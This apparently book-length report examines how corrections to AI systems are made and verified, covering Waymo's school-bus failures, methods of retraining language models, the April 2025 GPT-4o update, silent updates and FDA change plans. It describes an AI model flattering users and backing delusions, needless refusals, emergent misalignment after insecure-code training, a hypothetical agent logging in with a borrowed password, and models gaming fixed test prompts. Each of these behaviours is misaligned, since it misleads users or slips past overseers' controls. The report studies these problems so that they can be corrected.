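A simple rule gives the number of encounters that would be convincing. Let p be the true chance of failure in each encounter, and suppose that encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

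(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Encounters without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 1 in 7 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The approximation is slightly off for 20 encounters, so the table uses the exact equation. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show that its cars fail at most once in 1,000 encounters. If one failure occurred, it would need about 4,700 encounters in total.

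How long this takes depends on how often the fleet meets stopped school buses. At 100 a day, Waymo could collect the evidence in 30 school days, but at ten a day it would need more than a school year and a half. The target may also be too lenient, because a fleet that meets 100 stopped buses a day and fails once in 1,000 encounters illegally passes a bus every two school weeks on average.

Fixes for very rare events, such as the Cruise collision, are even harder to check. A company would need 300 million miles without a recurrence to show from driving alone that a correction had brought the rate below one in 100 million miles, the low end of Cruise's estimate. That is more than the 270 million miles in Waymo's analysis.

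The rule is also optimistic in several ways:

- Encounters aren't independent. Three thousand passes of the same bus at the same sunny stop say little about a bus behind a truck at dusk. If only 60 of the encounters were after dark, the upper bound for darkness is 3/60, or 5%.
- Somebody has to notice the failures. If cameras catch only half of them, the company needs twice as many encounters.
- New software restarts the count, unless the developer can show that the change doesn't affect how the car treats buses. (For systems that go on learning, a regulator may approve certain changes in advance.)

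Evidence against a fix accumulates much faster than evidence for it. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of two or more failures in the first 100 encounters would be less than 1 in 200. A regulator that sees two failures that early can reject the fix within days. Nobody outside Waymo could make this calculation for Austin, because the school district knew how many violations its cameras had recorded but not how many buses the cars had encountered. Regulators should therefore require companies to report encounters as well as failures.

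Simulation can shorten the wait. A developer can replay every recorded violation with the new software, then vary the light, the traffic and the position of the bus thousands of times. A fix that fails the replay is inadequate. But engineers have usually tuned the fix to those same recordings, so passing is weaker evidence than it seems. A regulator could withhold some recordings from the developer and test the fix on them. A simulator also may not reproduce the glare or dirt that interfered with the real sensors.

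### What a regulator should accept meanwhile

Regulators have to decide long before a fleet has recorded 3,000 encounters. Article 79 gives a company at most 15 working days to correct a system, and a fleet would have to meet 200 stopped buses every working day to reach 3,000 in that time. At the deadline, the authority will usually know that the company has installed a correction but not how well it works. NHTSA was in a similar position in December 2025, when Waymo reported a remedy that was only weeks old.

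A regulator could suspend the whole system until the evidence is complete. That would be hard to justify for Waymo because, given its crash record, taking all its cars off the road for a year could lead to more injuries than the school-bus fault would. Suspension is more reasonable for a system with no such record, or one that people can easily do without.

A regulator could instead accept the developer's word and wait for complaints. In Austin, this approach left children exposed to a fault that the company believed it had fixed, and it relied on a school district that happened to have cameras on its buses. Most places where autonomous systems work have no such observer.

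A narrow restriction is usually better than either. The Austin district's request would have kept Waymo's cars away from schools for a few hours a day without affecting the rest of the service. California's freeway ban was similarly narrow, since the cars could still carry passengers on city streets. Such a restriction causes the public little inconvenience and removes most of the danger. It also gives the company a reason to produce evidence quickly, unlike a recall that is already formally complete.

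Cars that never meet a school bus produce no evidence of how the software behaves around one. The company can gather that evidence by sending out cars with a trained driver ready to brake, and recording what the software would have done. A driver who brakes early may hide whether the car would have stopped by itself, so engineers should replay those cases afterwards. Once supervised cars have a long enough clean record, the regulator can let driverless cars back in stages, beginning with quiet streets in daylight.

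Before the results come in, the regulator should set the failure rate it will accept, the number of encounters it wants, and the number of failures that will end the trial. Otherwise, the company will be tempted to explain each failure away as a special case. The acceptable rate should depend on how bad a failure is. One failure in 1,000 encounters might be acceptable for a car that waits too long behind a parked bus, but not for one that drives past children.

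A recall with no fix, like one of Waymo's two in November 2026, calls for the strictest interim measures, because there is nothing yet to test. A manufacturer whose vehicles are privately owned can only warn the owners and hope they drive less. Waymo, by contrast, controls its whole fleet and can keep its cars away from the situation that caused the recall, so a regulator has little reason to let them keep encountering it until there is a fix.

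When a correction changes which of two serious moral requirements takes priority, a regulator needs to measure the effects, but the measurements can't settle whether the change is right. Suppose a revised triage tool halves the number of frail patients who collapse while waiting but makes new arrivals wait six minutes longer. Even after verifying both figures, the regulator must decide whether the reduction in collapses justifies the longer wait. It should publish the figures with its decision so that patients and hospitals can contest it.

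## Changing the behaviour of a trained model

Tesla ended its cars' rolling stops by disabling a rule that its engineers had written. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, rather than from such rules. The model produces each word by running the conversation so far through a long series of calculations with these weights. Software sets them during training by repeatedly comparing the model's output with the output the developer wants and adjusting the weights very slightly to bring the two closer. After enough of these steps, the model may have a habit of praising bad business plans, but no single weight contains that habit.

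The weights that contribute to the praise also contribute to politeness, grammar and knowledge of business, so an engineer who changes them to reduce the praise may change the rest too. Developers therefore can't fully predict the effects of any correction. They have several methods, which differ in how much they disturb the model's other abilities and behaviour.

### Seven methods

Suppose a developer wants its model to stop telling users that their bad business plans are excellent. The table lists methods for changing this behaviour, from shallowest to deepest. The speeds are rough and exclude the time needed for careful testing.

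| Method | What the developer puts in | What changes | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the specification | A clearer rule about praise | Only the document, until the next round of training | Weeks or more |
| Changing standing instructions | A sentence such as "point out serious flaws" | The text that the model receives before each conversation | Hours |
| Adding a filter | A second program that checks requests or answers | Which answers reach the user | Days |
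| Further training | Examples of honest answers, or scores that reward honesty | Many weights, each slightly | Days to weeks |
| Editing stored associations | A replacement for one particular fact | A small set of weights | Hours |
| Removing learned material | Examples of what the model should no longer know | The weights that help to produce it | Days to weeks |
| Returning to an earlier version | A saved copy of the model | Every weight at once | About a day |

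### Wording, instructions and filters

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions that a new specification can be trained into a model by scoring the model's answers partly on whether they agree with the Model Spec. Developers can also train a model on documents that describe the behaviour they want. Either way, the text is one of many inputs to training, and the model may not end up following it.

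Standing instructions, which engineers call the system prompt, are much quicker to change. The developer adds a few sentences, and every new conversation begins with them. If they make things worse, the developer can delete them the same day. But the weights stay the same, so the old behaviour may return in a long conversation or when a user pushes for it. In Mahajan's experiment, models often failed to follow their own stated rankings even when shown them, which is a reason not to expect much from a sentence about priorities. Changing one product's instructions also has no effect on the products of other companies that rent the same model and write their own instructions.

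A filter works best on content that is recognisable from the text alone, such as instructions for making a bomb. It does little against flattery, because the same praise can be accurate about one plan and false about another. Filters also block harmless answers, and when harm is rare, they can block more harmless answers than harmful ones. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful answers but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of the answers it blocks are harmless.

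Activation steering, a newer technique, changes a model's internal computation without changing its weights. As a model works on an answer, each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. Researchers estimate which direction in those numbers corresponds to a behaviour such as flattery, then push the activations the opposite way whenever the model runs. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others, covering 67 behaviours in three models with public weights. They found that side effects were common and often asymmetric, meaning that steering one behaviour could change a second even when steering the second did not change the first.

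Among 67 behaviours, there are 4,422 ordered pairs in which changing one behaviour could affect the other, far too many to check by hand after each correction. But Ong and colleagues could largely predict the side effects before steering the model. The size of the side effects depended mainly on which behaviour the researchers were trying to change, and their direction could often be predicted from the model's ordinary activations. A developer could use such predictions to decide which side effects to test for first.

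### Further training and its side effects

Developers usually make lasting changes to a model's behaviour by training it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Training on a narrow task can change behaviour far outside it. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) summarises two experiments by Betley and colleagues. Models trained to write insecure code became misaligned more broadly, behaving in ways their developers would not want even on questions unrelated to code. Models trained on outdated bird names began to behave in other ways as if they belonged to the nineteenth century.

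In the insecure-code experiment, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to selected questions about a fifth of the time. The effect went away when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was no safer, so the difference probably came from what the examples implied about the kind of assistant that would write it.

Moral corrections are especially likely to give a model a character its developer didn't intend, because an example of how to rank two values nearly always implies something about the character of the person ranking them. For example, a developer might train a model on frank criticism of business plans to make it honest, but a harsh adviser would have written much the same criticism as an honest one. Adding examples in which the adviser is both frank and kind should reduce the ambiguity, though nobody can be sure which character the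 training will bring out.

*Behavioral Couplings* suggests that training on documents can link two behaviours to the same character without any visible effect. When the developer later fine-tunes the model on one of the behaviours, the other appears as well, and it may be misaligned. A developer who tested the model before the fine-tuning would have found nothing wrong. Each correction therefore calls for new tests of behaviours the developer did not intend to change.

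Excessive caution is a more familiar side effect. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them. Zhang and colleagues found needless refusals in all the frontier models they studied, although tests of finished models can't show which correction caused them.

### Editing and removing what a model has learned

If a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", researchers can trace which weights contribute most to that answer and alter them until the model writes "Rome". This is useful when a conflict comes from a wrong fact, for example if a medical model recommends a drug too readily because it underrates the danger to older patients. But a model edited to place the tower in Rome may still give directions to it from the Louvre, because the edit changes one association and not everything that follows from it. A model's ranking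 of kindness and honesty is even less suitable for editing, since it affects almost every answer.

Removing learned material, or unlearning, usually means training the model to do badly on one subject, such as how to make a nerve agent, and as well as before on all others. The model may still have the knowledge and only stop showing it, in which case a little further training can bring it back. The surest method is to train a new model without the material, which takes months and a great deal of money. Even successful removal only re-ranks the two requirements, in the Delft philosophers' sense, because it withholds the same knowledge from a poisoner and from a doctor treating a poisoned patient.

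Any of these methods can damage a model in unexpected ways. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes software that looks for such damage by comparing a model's answers before and after a change. In one comparison, the suspected side effects included invented titles and plots, wrong dates, self-contradictions and answers with blanks in them. The altered model also produced off-topic text about subjects such as K-pop and legal gossip. A developer who tested only the behaviour it meant to change would have missed these problems.

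Returning to an earlier version avoids most of these surprises, because the developer already knows how the old model behaves in use. But the old model's faults come back, and users lose whatever the new version did better. Reverting also doesn't help with a conflict that every earlier version handled just as badly. It suits a recent change that went wrong, as happened at OpenAI in the spring of 2025.

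### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. It began releasing another on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day.

The new version flattered people, behaviour usually called sycophancy. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI later wrote that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

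OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the standing instructions, an imperfect repair that quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which was a more reliable repair but took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

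Harmless changes to a model's training can add up to a harmful one. Suppose, using invented figures, that the main training signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' approval gives the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 5.8. The flattering answer scores higher once the main signal's share falls below 4/7, or about 57%. A change that takes 12 percentage points from that share is safe on its own, because it leaves the share at 68%. Two such changes leave it at 56%, and training begins to favour flattery.

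Weighting reward signals therefore ranks values, even if nobody thinks of it that way. In this example, the weights put approval above honesty, although no engineer decided that they should.

### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

Before releasing this version, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations and let a small number of users try the model. Most of the results were good, and the users seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged their reaction partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that had helped to cause the problem, and a test of what people enjoy can't detect flattery if they enjoy being flattered.

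None of OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-4o before release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and few of the people GPT-4o flattered had asked for anything harmful.

The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, though none named sycophancy. OpenAI chose to act on the favourable figures rather than the testers' impressions, and has since called this the wrong decision. The testers were in much the same position as the nurses who override the triage tool.

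OpenAI published two accounts. The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said that the answers had been "overly supportive but disingenuous". The programmer Simon Willison had found it thin, but Willison (2025) compared the longer account of 2 May to a good postmortem of the kind that engineers write after a service fails. It committed the company to several changes:

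- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, even if the evidence is only testers' impressions and the user tests look good.
- Evaluations of sycophancy become part of the checks before release.
- Some versions go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The rule about testers' impressions is probably the most valuable one for moral conflicts, because a new kind of conflict will rarely have its own test yet. But testers may dislike a change merely because it is unfamiliar, and if vague unease could always stop a release, it would delay some good corrections too.

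The first account also included a promise to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is a better measure than clicks, but users could be satisfied for years with a system that never contradicts them. A developer also needs evidence of whether the advice was true and whether it helped them.

### Pleasing users and being honest with them

The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed this out to Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback, and found it worrying that the company had released a model so unlike the one it wanted. The defect was therefore in the update, and rewriting the specification would not have fixed it.

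A moral conflict underlay the defect. A developer has no duty to please people as such, but it does owe them kindness, respect and honesty. A model can usually provide all three. For example, it can tell someone with a weak business plan that the idea is original and that the rent will bankrupt them within a year. That answer may get fewer thumbs-up than pure praise, and training that rewards approval will gradually remove the part about the rent. In such cases the conflict is mainly between honesty and a poor measure of kindness, so a better measure removes most of it.

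The rollback restored the earlier balance between warmth and candour, but some of the conflict between them remains. Suppose someone shares the poem they read at their mother's funeral and asks whether it is good. A model can praise the feeling in it and avoid the question, or it can answer and hurt the person. Reasonable people would disagree about which is better, and it may depend on whether the person plans to publish the poem.

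OpenAI's other response was to give users more control, including a choice of several default personalities. This suits matters of taste, but it is a less convincing way to decide how honest the model should be, because some of the people flattery harms most are among the most likely to choose a flattering adviser. Users should be able to choose how the model phrases the truth, but not whether it tells the truth.

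### Ranking the rules in advance

A developer can write down which requirement takes priority to try to keep such rankings from emerging by accident. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft that the company opened to public consultation in September 2026, does this for Microsoft's own models. The code should guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*).

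According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026), Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to arrange transfers between wards. One evening a transfer needs the approval of a manager who has gone home, and the agent finds the manager's password in a shared file. It could log in as the manager and move the patient, but under Microsoft's draft it should leave the transfer undone and report why.

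Philosophers call the strictest kind of ranking lexical. People who use one compare the options on the most important value first and consider the next value only to break a tie, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first is the same. In the invented figures for GPT-4o, enough approval could outweigh honesty, which could not happen under a lexical ranking with honesty on top. Such a ranking is also easier to test, since a single case of an agent borrowing a password shows a breach, however much the patient gained.

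### What a strict ranking costs

The first drawback is that the task goes unfinished. Usually this means the patient spends a night on the wrong ward, but sometimes the patient needed the intensive-care bed. Like the Model Spec's default to inaction, failing a task is a choice that harms people too, and a developer that prefers failure to a workaround should tell the hospitals that buy the agent.

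The argument for accepting this drawback is that nobody can yet rely on an agent to tell good workarounds from bad ones. If it borrows a password to help a patient, it may also borrow one to meet a deadline. People usually notice a failed task and can take over, but a successful workaround may go unnoticed for months, leaving the hospital unaware that its approval rule is causing trouble. This argument is persuasive when a person is available and has time to step in. It is much weaker in an emergency, when a ten-minute delay may make it too late to complete the task.

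An agent with a strict ranking also follows badly written rules without exception. If the approval rule should never have covered emergencies, the agent will repeat the mistake every time, while a human clerk would probably have telephoned someone. The hospital can reduce this problem by having a manager on call who can approve exceptions. The agent can then obey the rule and still get the patient a bed, so the opportunity set has grown. The hospital should also record every task that fails because of a rule, since a rule that keeps appearing in that record probably needs revision.

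Finally, the developer has to train the model to follow the document's ranking. Reinforcement learning usually combines several signals into one score, so a strict ranking in the document can become a trade-off in training, as happened with honesty and approval in GPT-4o. A developer can give the lowest possible score to any answer that breaks a top rule, but a model trained too heavily in this way may give up on tasks that no rule forbids. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when the draft was published, so there is no evidence of how large any of these problems would be.

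### Changes that nobody announces

OpenAI expected its April update to be fairly subtle, so it made no special announcement. Its release notes contained too little about what had changed, so outsiders had to find out for themselves. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its standing instructions, and then compared them with the instructions after the rollback.

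*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how common such gaps are. The paper calls a change silent if it materially affects how a system behaves for its users and the provider does not publicly disclose it. Such a change can come from new weights, but also from new instructions, a new filter, or a decision to send some requests to a cheaper model. The paper scores nine companies that offer their own models through an API, the interface by which other firms' software uses a model. The average score was 16.4 points out of 37 (44.4%), with a range from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

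| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Keeps public release notes or a changelog | 8 |
| Publishes safety results as figures | 7 |
| Says in the notes when a change affects safety | 2 |
| Names the exact version that a safety evaluation covered | 1, and only in part |
| Lets outsiders match the model they are using to its evaluation | 0 |

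Most of the nine companies announce new models and publish serious safety work, but only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) document how the behaviour of an existing model has changed. DeepSeek released ten successive versions under the same name, "deepseek-chat", over nineteen months, though it did at least list them. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated version its chatbot was using.

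The scores measure what companies disclose, so a low score does not prove misconduct. A company may keep excellent internal records that an auditor with access could inspect. One person did the scoring, though a co-author then checked the evidence behind it. The zero in the last row is more reliable than the totals because the researchers searched for counterexamples and found none.

### Why a secret change defeats verification

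To verify a correction, someone has to test the corrected model and know that users are getting that model and that it hasn't changed since. Suppose a researcher sends a chatbot 300 bad business plans after a correction, and none of its replies are flattering. By the rule of three (3/300), the failure rate on similar plans is probably below 1%. If the company changes the chatbot's standing instructions a week later without announcing it, the result no longer describes the system in use, and the researcher won't know to repeat the test.

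A bad result is just as hard to interpret. If the flattery returns, the correction may have failed, a later update may have undone it, or the researcher's requests may have gone to another version. Each calls for a different remedy, and different people may be at fault. A company that believes it has solved the problem also can't prove it to outsiders.

Deployers have the same difficulty. The firm behind the triage tool can protect itself from unannounced changes by keeping its tool on one dated version of the language model it rents, which five of the nine providers document as an option. But that version keeps its faults, so the developer's next correction won't reach the hospital's patients until the firm moves to a newer one. The firm can decide when to move only if the developer tells it what the new version corrects.

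Contracts make outside checks harder still. Six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or competing uses in ways that could discourage independent tests. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who run such tests in good faith. They also propose that three kinds of change should trigger a duty:

- If a model's abilities or its refusals shift beyond a set threshold, the provider evaluates it again in full.
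- If its answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift too far, the provider updates the documentation.
- If the provider changes a component such as the standing instructions, a filter or the routing of requests, it discloses this within a fixed period.

The drift trigger might have caught the April update if the prompts had included people asking for advice. A company could train its models to respond consistently to the known prompts while their other behaviour changes, so the researchers suggest rotating the tests or keeping some private. Where to set the thresholds is partly a moral question, because someone has to decide which behaviours matter enough to measure.

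Identifying a model version is technically feasible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code computed from the files. Altering the files changes the code, so an evaluator who records it can check later that the same files are in use.

Developers have some good reasons for discretion. A detailed description of a new filter would help people evade it, and having to publish a report before each change would delay repairs to a dangerous model. Disclosing only which component changed addresses most of these concerns, because a provider can say that it changed a filter on a certain day without describing how the filter works, and can report this after the change. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still have rewritten GPT-4o's instructions late on a Sunday night and logged the change on Monday.

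## Systems that keep learning after release

An adaptive system keeps learning from use after release, so its behaviour keeps changing without anyone deciding to change it. By contrast, somebody at OpenAI decided to change GPT-4o's instructions on a Sunday night. The developer of an adaptive system can correct a behaviour and find that it has returned within a month.

### How released systems learn

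Released systems learn in three main ways, and each calls for a different kind of correction.

| | What changes | Example | What a correction has to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch updates | The developer gathers data from use, retrains the model and releases a new version | Diagnostic software retrained on new scans | The next version |
| Stored memories | The weights stay fixed, but the system keeps notes about each user and reads them later | A chatbot that remembers a user's tastes | The model and the notes |
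| Learning in use | The system adjusts its own weights or settings as data arrive | A video feed that shifts with every click | The present settings and whatever the system learns from |

*Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), which proposes ways to evaluate medical AI, treats retraining in stages as a possible middle ground between models that never change and models that update with every new example. A developer who retrains in stages can test each version before anyone relies on it.

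Stored memories are easy to overlook because they don't change the model itself. Suppose a chatbot has noted that a user prefers encouragement to criticism. The developer then retrains the model to be franker about business plans, but the model still reads the old note before answering that user and may go on flattering them. An advantage of notes over weights is that people can read them and delete the ones that cause trouble.

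In late 2026, developers seem to rely on batch updates for most systems whose mistakes can do serious harm. Language models, for example, usually come in named or dated versions. Chatbots often add memory to fixed weights, as ChatGPT already did in April 2025. The most familiar systems that learn in use are recommendation feeds, advertising and spam filters, where new data arrive constantly and most single mistakes do little harm. These systems still raise moral conflicts, such as between showing a teenager what holds their attention and protecting them from one dieting video after another.

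In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from users and imitated a teenager, on Twitter. Some users set out to teach it racist and misogynistic abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Tay is weaker evidence about learning than people often assume, because some of the worst posts came from users telling it to repeat their words. It also wasn't a moral conflict, because no serious requirement favoured the abuse. But it shows that developers may have very little time to correct a system that learns from the public.

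### How a correction wears off

Learning can undo a correction. Suppose the home-care robot learns from its users how far away to wait after they tell it to leave (all figures here are invented). It used to return to its charging station, 10 metres away. After several falls by users, the developer changes the distance to 1 metre so that the robot can light the way and offer an arm. But the learning process still rewards the robot for avoiding complaints, and users complain least when it waits 10 metres away, so the robot learns to move back to that distance.

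Let d be the present distance, d* the distance that feedback rewards, and η (the Greek letter eta) the fraction of the gap that each update closes:

new d = d + η(d* − d)

Each update therefore leaves 1 − η of the gap. At the start, the gap is exactly as large as the correction, so the share of the correction left after t updates is

(1 − η)ᵗ

With η = 0.05, the robot behaves like this:

| Updates since the correction | Share of the correction left | Where the robot waits |
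|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 metre away |
| 1 | 95% | 1.5 metres |
| 14 | 49% | 5.6 metres |
| 30 | 21% | 8.1 metres |
| 60 | 5% | 9.6 metres |

If the robot updates every night, about half of the correction is gone in two weeks and nearly all of it in two months. A test on the day of the correction would have shown no problem. To lose no more than a tenth of the correction, a developer would have to check it after every second update. A regulator would also struggle to collect enough clean encounters to verify the correction, because the updates would change the robot between the first encounter and the last.

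Slower learning only delays the loss. With η = 0.01, half of the correction is gone after 69 updates instead of 14. To make the correction last, the developer has to change the objective, which is what the learning process rewards. Suppose the objective counts falls as well as complaints, and the best-rewarded distance becomes 2 metres. Under the same equation, the robot's waiting distance then moves towards 2 metres and stays there. The developer should change the setting too, because with the new objective alone, a robot that starts at 10 metres would still be waiting 5.9 metres away after 14 updates.

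Another option is a fixed limit that learning can't cross. If the robot may never wait more than 2 metres away, it reaches that limit on the third update and stays there, because the old objective keeps pushing it outwards. The limit protects the user, but it also determines where the robot waits, so the developer should choose it as carefully as the original correction.

A real model is more complicated than this. It may not represent distance as a single number, and feedback changes from week to week. It can also lose a correction even when no reward favours undoing it. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* describes a trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn new information, and stability, the ability to keep what the model already knows. A robot that learns the layout of a new flat might get worse at staying close to its user simply because both abilities depend on some of the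 same weights.

The feedback may also be right. Users who complain about a robot one metre away may be objecting to a loss of privacy that the developer underestimated. The developer should find out why people objected to a correction before restoring it.

### Copies that grow apart

If each robot learns from its own user, 5,000 robots that were identical when sold may all behave differently a year later. One still waits 10 metres away, another has settled at 3, and a third has learned nothing about refusals because its user never sends it away. An update that moves every robot 9 metres closer would suit only the first. Resetting them all to 1 metre would work, but it would also discard what some of them had rightly learned, for example that a particular woman panics when anything stands between her and the door.

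Divergence between robots also weakens the evidence that a fix works. A company can't infer much about the other 4,999 robots from 300 clean trials with one, and it can't run 300 trials in every home. It could test a random sample, but a sample of 100 could easily miss a fault that only 20 robots have learned.

Companies can keep all copies of a robot alike by pooling the lessons from all users and sending every robot the same update. One fix then works for every copy, but a bad lesson from a few homes can spread to every home overnight. Pooling also removes much of the benefit of a robot that adapts to its own user.

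### Learning from its own results

A learning system's actions also affect the data it learns from later. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients with clear complaints and 1,000 with vague ones, and 100 in each group have a serious infection. The triage tool ranks the first group high, and doctors test 80% of them. It ranks the second group low, and doctors test only 20%. If infected patients are as likely to be tested as others in their group, the hospital will record 80 infections in the first group and 20 in the second.

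A developer who retrains the tool on those records will teach it that the first group is four times as likely to be infected, although the true rates are equal. The next version may rank the second group even lower, so that doctors test even fewer of them. Checking the tool against the same records would make it look accurate. If the developer had corrected the ranking by hand in the meantime, retraining on the old records would bring the mistake back.

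The hospital can break this loop by testing some low-ranked patients at random. If it tested 100 of them, it would find about ten infections, the same rate it would find by testing everyone in the other group. About 90 people would have a blood test they didn't need. The hospital should also record which version of the tool ranked each patient, so that engineers can allow for the tool's influence on the data.

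Some feedback loops are harder to detect because the system changes what people ask for. If the home-care robot holds its user whenever she is unsteady, even if she objects, she may stop objecting because it is useless. The records then contain fewer refusals, and a learning process that counts refusals will make the robot more likely to hold her. Someone has to ask her whether she accepts being held or has just given up objecting.

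### Change plans for medical devices

Learning also makes it unclear which system a regulator approved. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) observes that regulators designed approval for products that stay fixed, whereas a self-evolving medical agent changes after deployment. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let manufacturers describe future changes in a "predetermined change control plan" when they apply for authorisation. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

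The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued that August. It is not binding, but it recommends that every plan have three parts:

- A description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It says whether people or software will make them, how often, and whether every device gets the same ones.
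- A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The earlier edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), gives examples of what a plan can cover. Under a plan, a manufacturer may retrain a model to make it more accurate, accept the same kind of input from new equipment, or improve results for a particular group of patients, but it cannot change the device's intended use. For example, software that helps doctors assess skin lesions could move to new phones with good enough cameras, but a version for patients would need a new application to the FDA. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical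 Devices* (2025) lists the same examples from the current edition.

The FDA will also consider plans that let software update itself, but it calls this an evolving area and suggests that manufacturers set limits on automatic updates. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

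One of FDA's examples, which comes close to a moral conflict, is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Frequent false alarms exhaust the staff, who may become slower to respond, but a less sensitive alarm may miss someone who is dying. Under the plan, the manufacturer may retrain the software to reduce false alarms if its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. By authorising the plan, FDA decides in advance how much sensitivity the manufacturer may give up to reduce false alarms.

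Comparing each update with the original device matters because small losses can add up. Suppose the margin is two percentage points and each of ten updates loses one point. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, all ten would pass and the device would be ten points worse. The third update would fail a comparison with the original. Developers of other learning systems could copy this rule to catch a correction that wears off in small steps.

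*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the diagnostic software Fibresolve was updated under a plan that required the new version to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers used each patient's data in no more than one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was no worse for particular groups of patients.

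Few manufacturers have taken this route. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found authorised plans for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The other 751 can't lawfully change themselves significantly without a new application. Plans may become more common, since Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists guidance on plans for medical devices in general among FDA's priorities for 2026.

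These plans cover only changes the manufacturer thought of beforehand, which is their main weakness in dealing with moral conflicts that appear after release. A plan can help to keep a known correction in place, but a correction for an unforeseen conflict will usually need a new application. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, note that approval sometimes takes more than a year. Manufacturers could reduce this problem by including the settings most likely to need correction, such as an alarm threshold, with a permitted range and a test for each. FDA also asks whether a plan has criteria for returning to an earlier version, which at least lets the manufacturer quickly undo an update that made a conflict worse.

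### Planned changes under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. Before release, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. If the system later undergoes a substantial modification, it counts as new and needs a fresh assessment. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment are not substantial modifications.

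Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, note that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the planning must be. Until standards settle this, they would treat retraining as substantial if it alters medically relevant performance recorded in the system's documentation. On this reading, a triage tool can become a new system when a supplier retrains the underlying language model, even if the triage firm did nothing. They would have the firm return to the last validated version while it reassesses, which is possible only if the supplier still offers that version.

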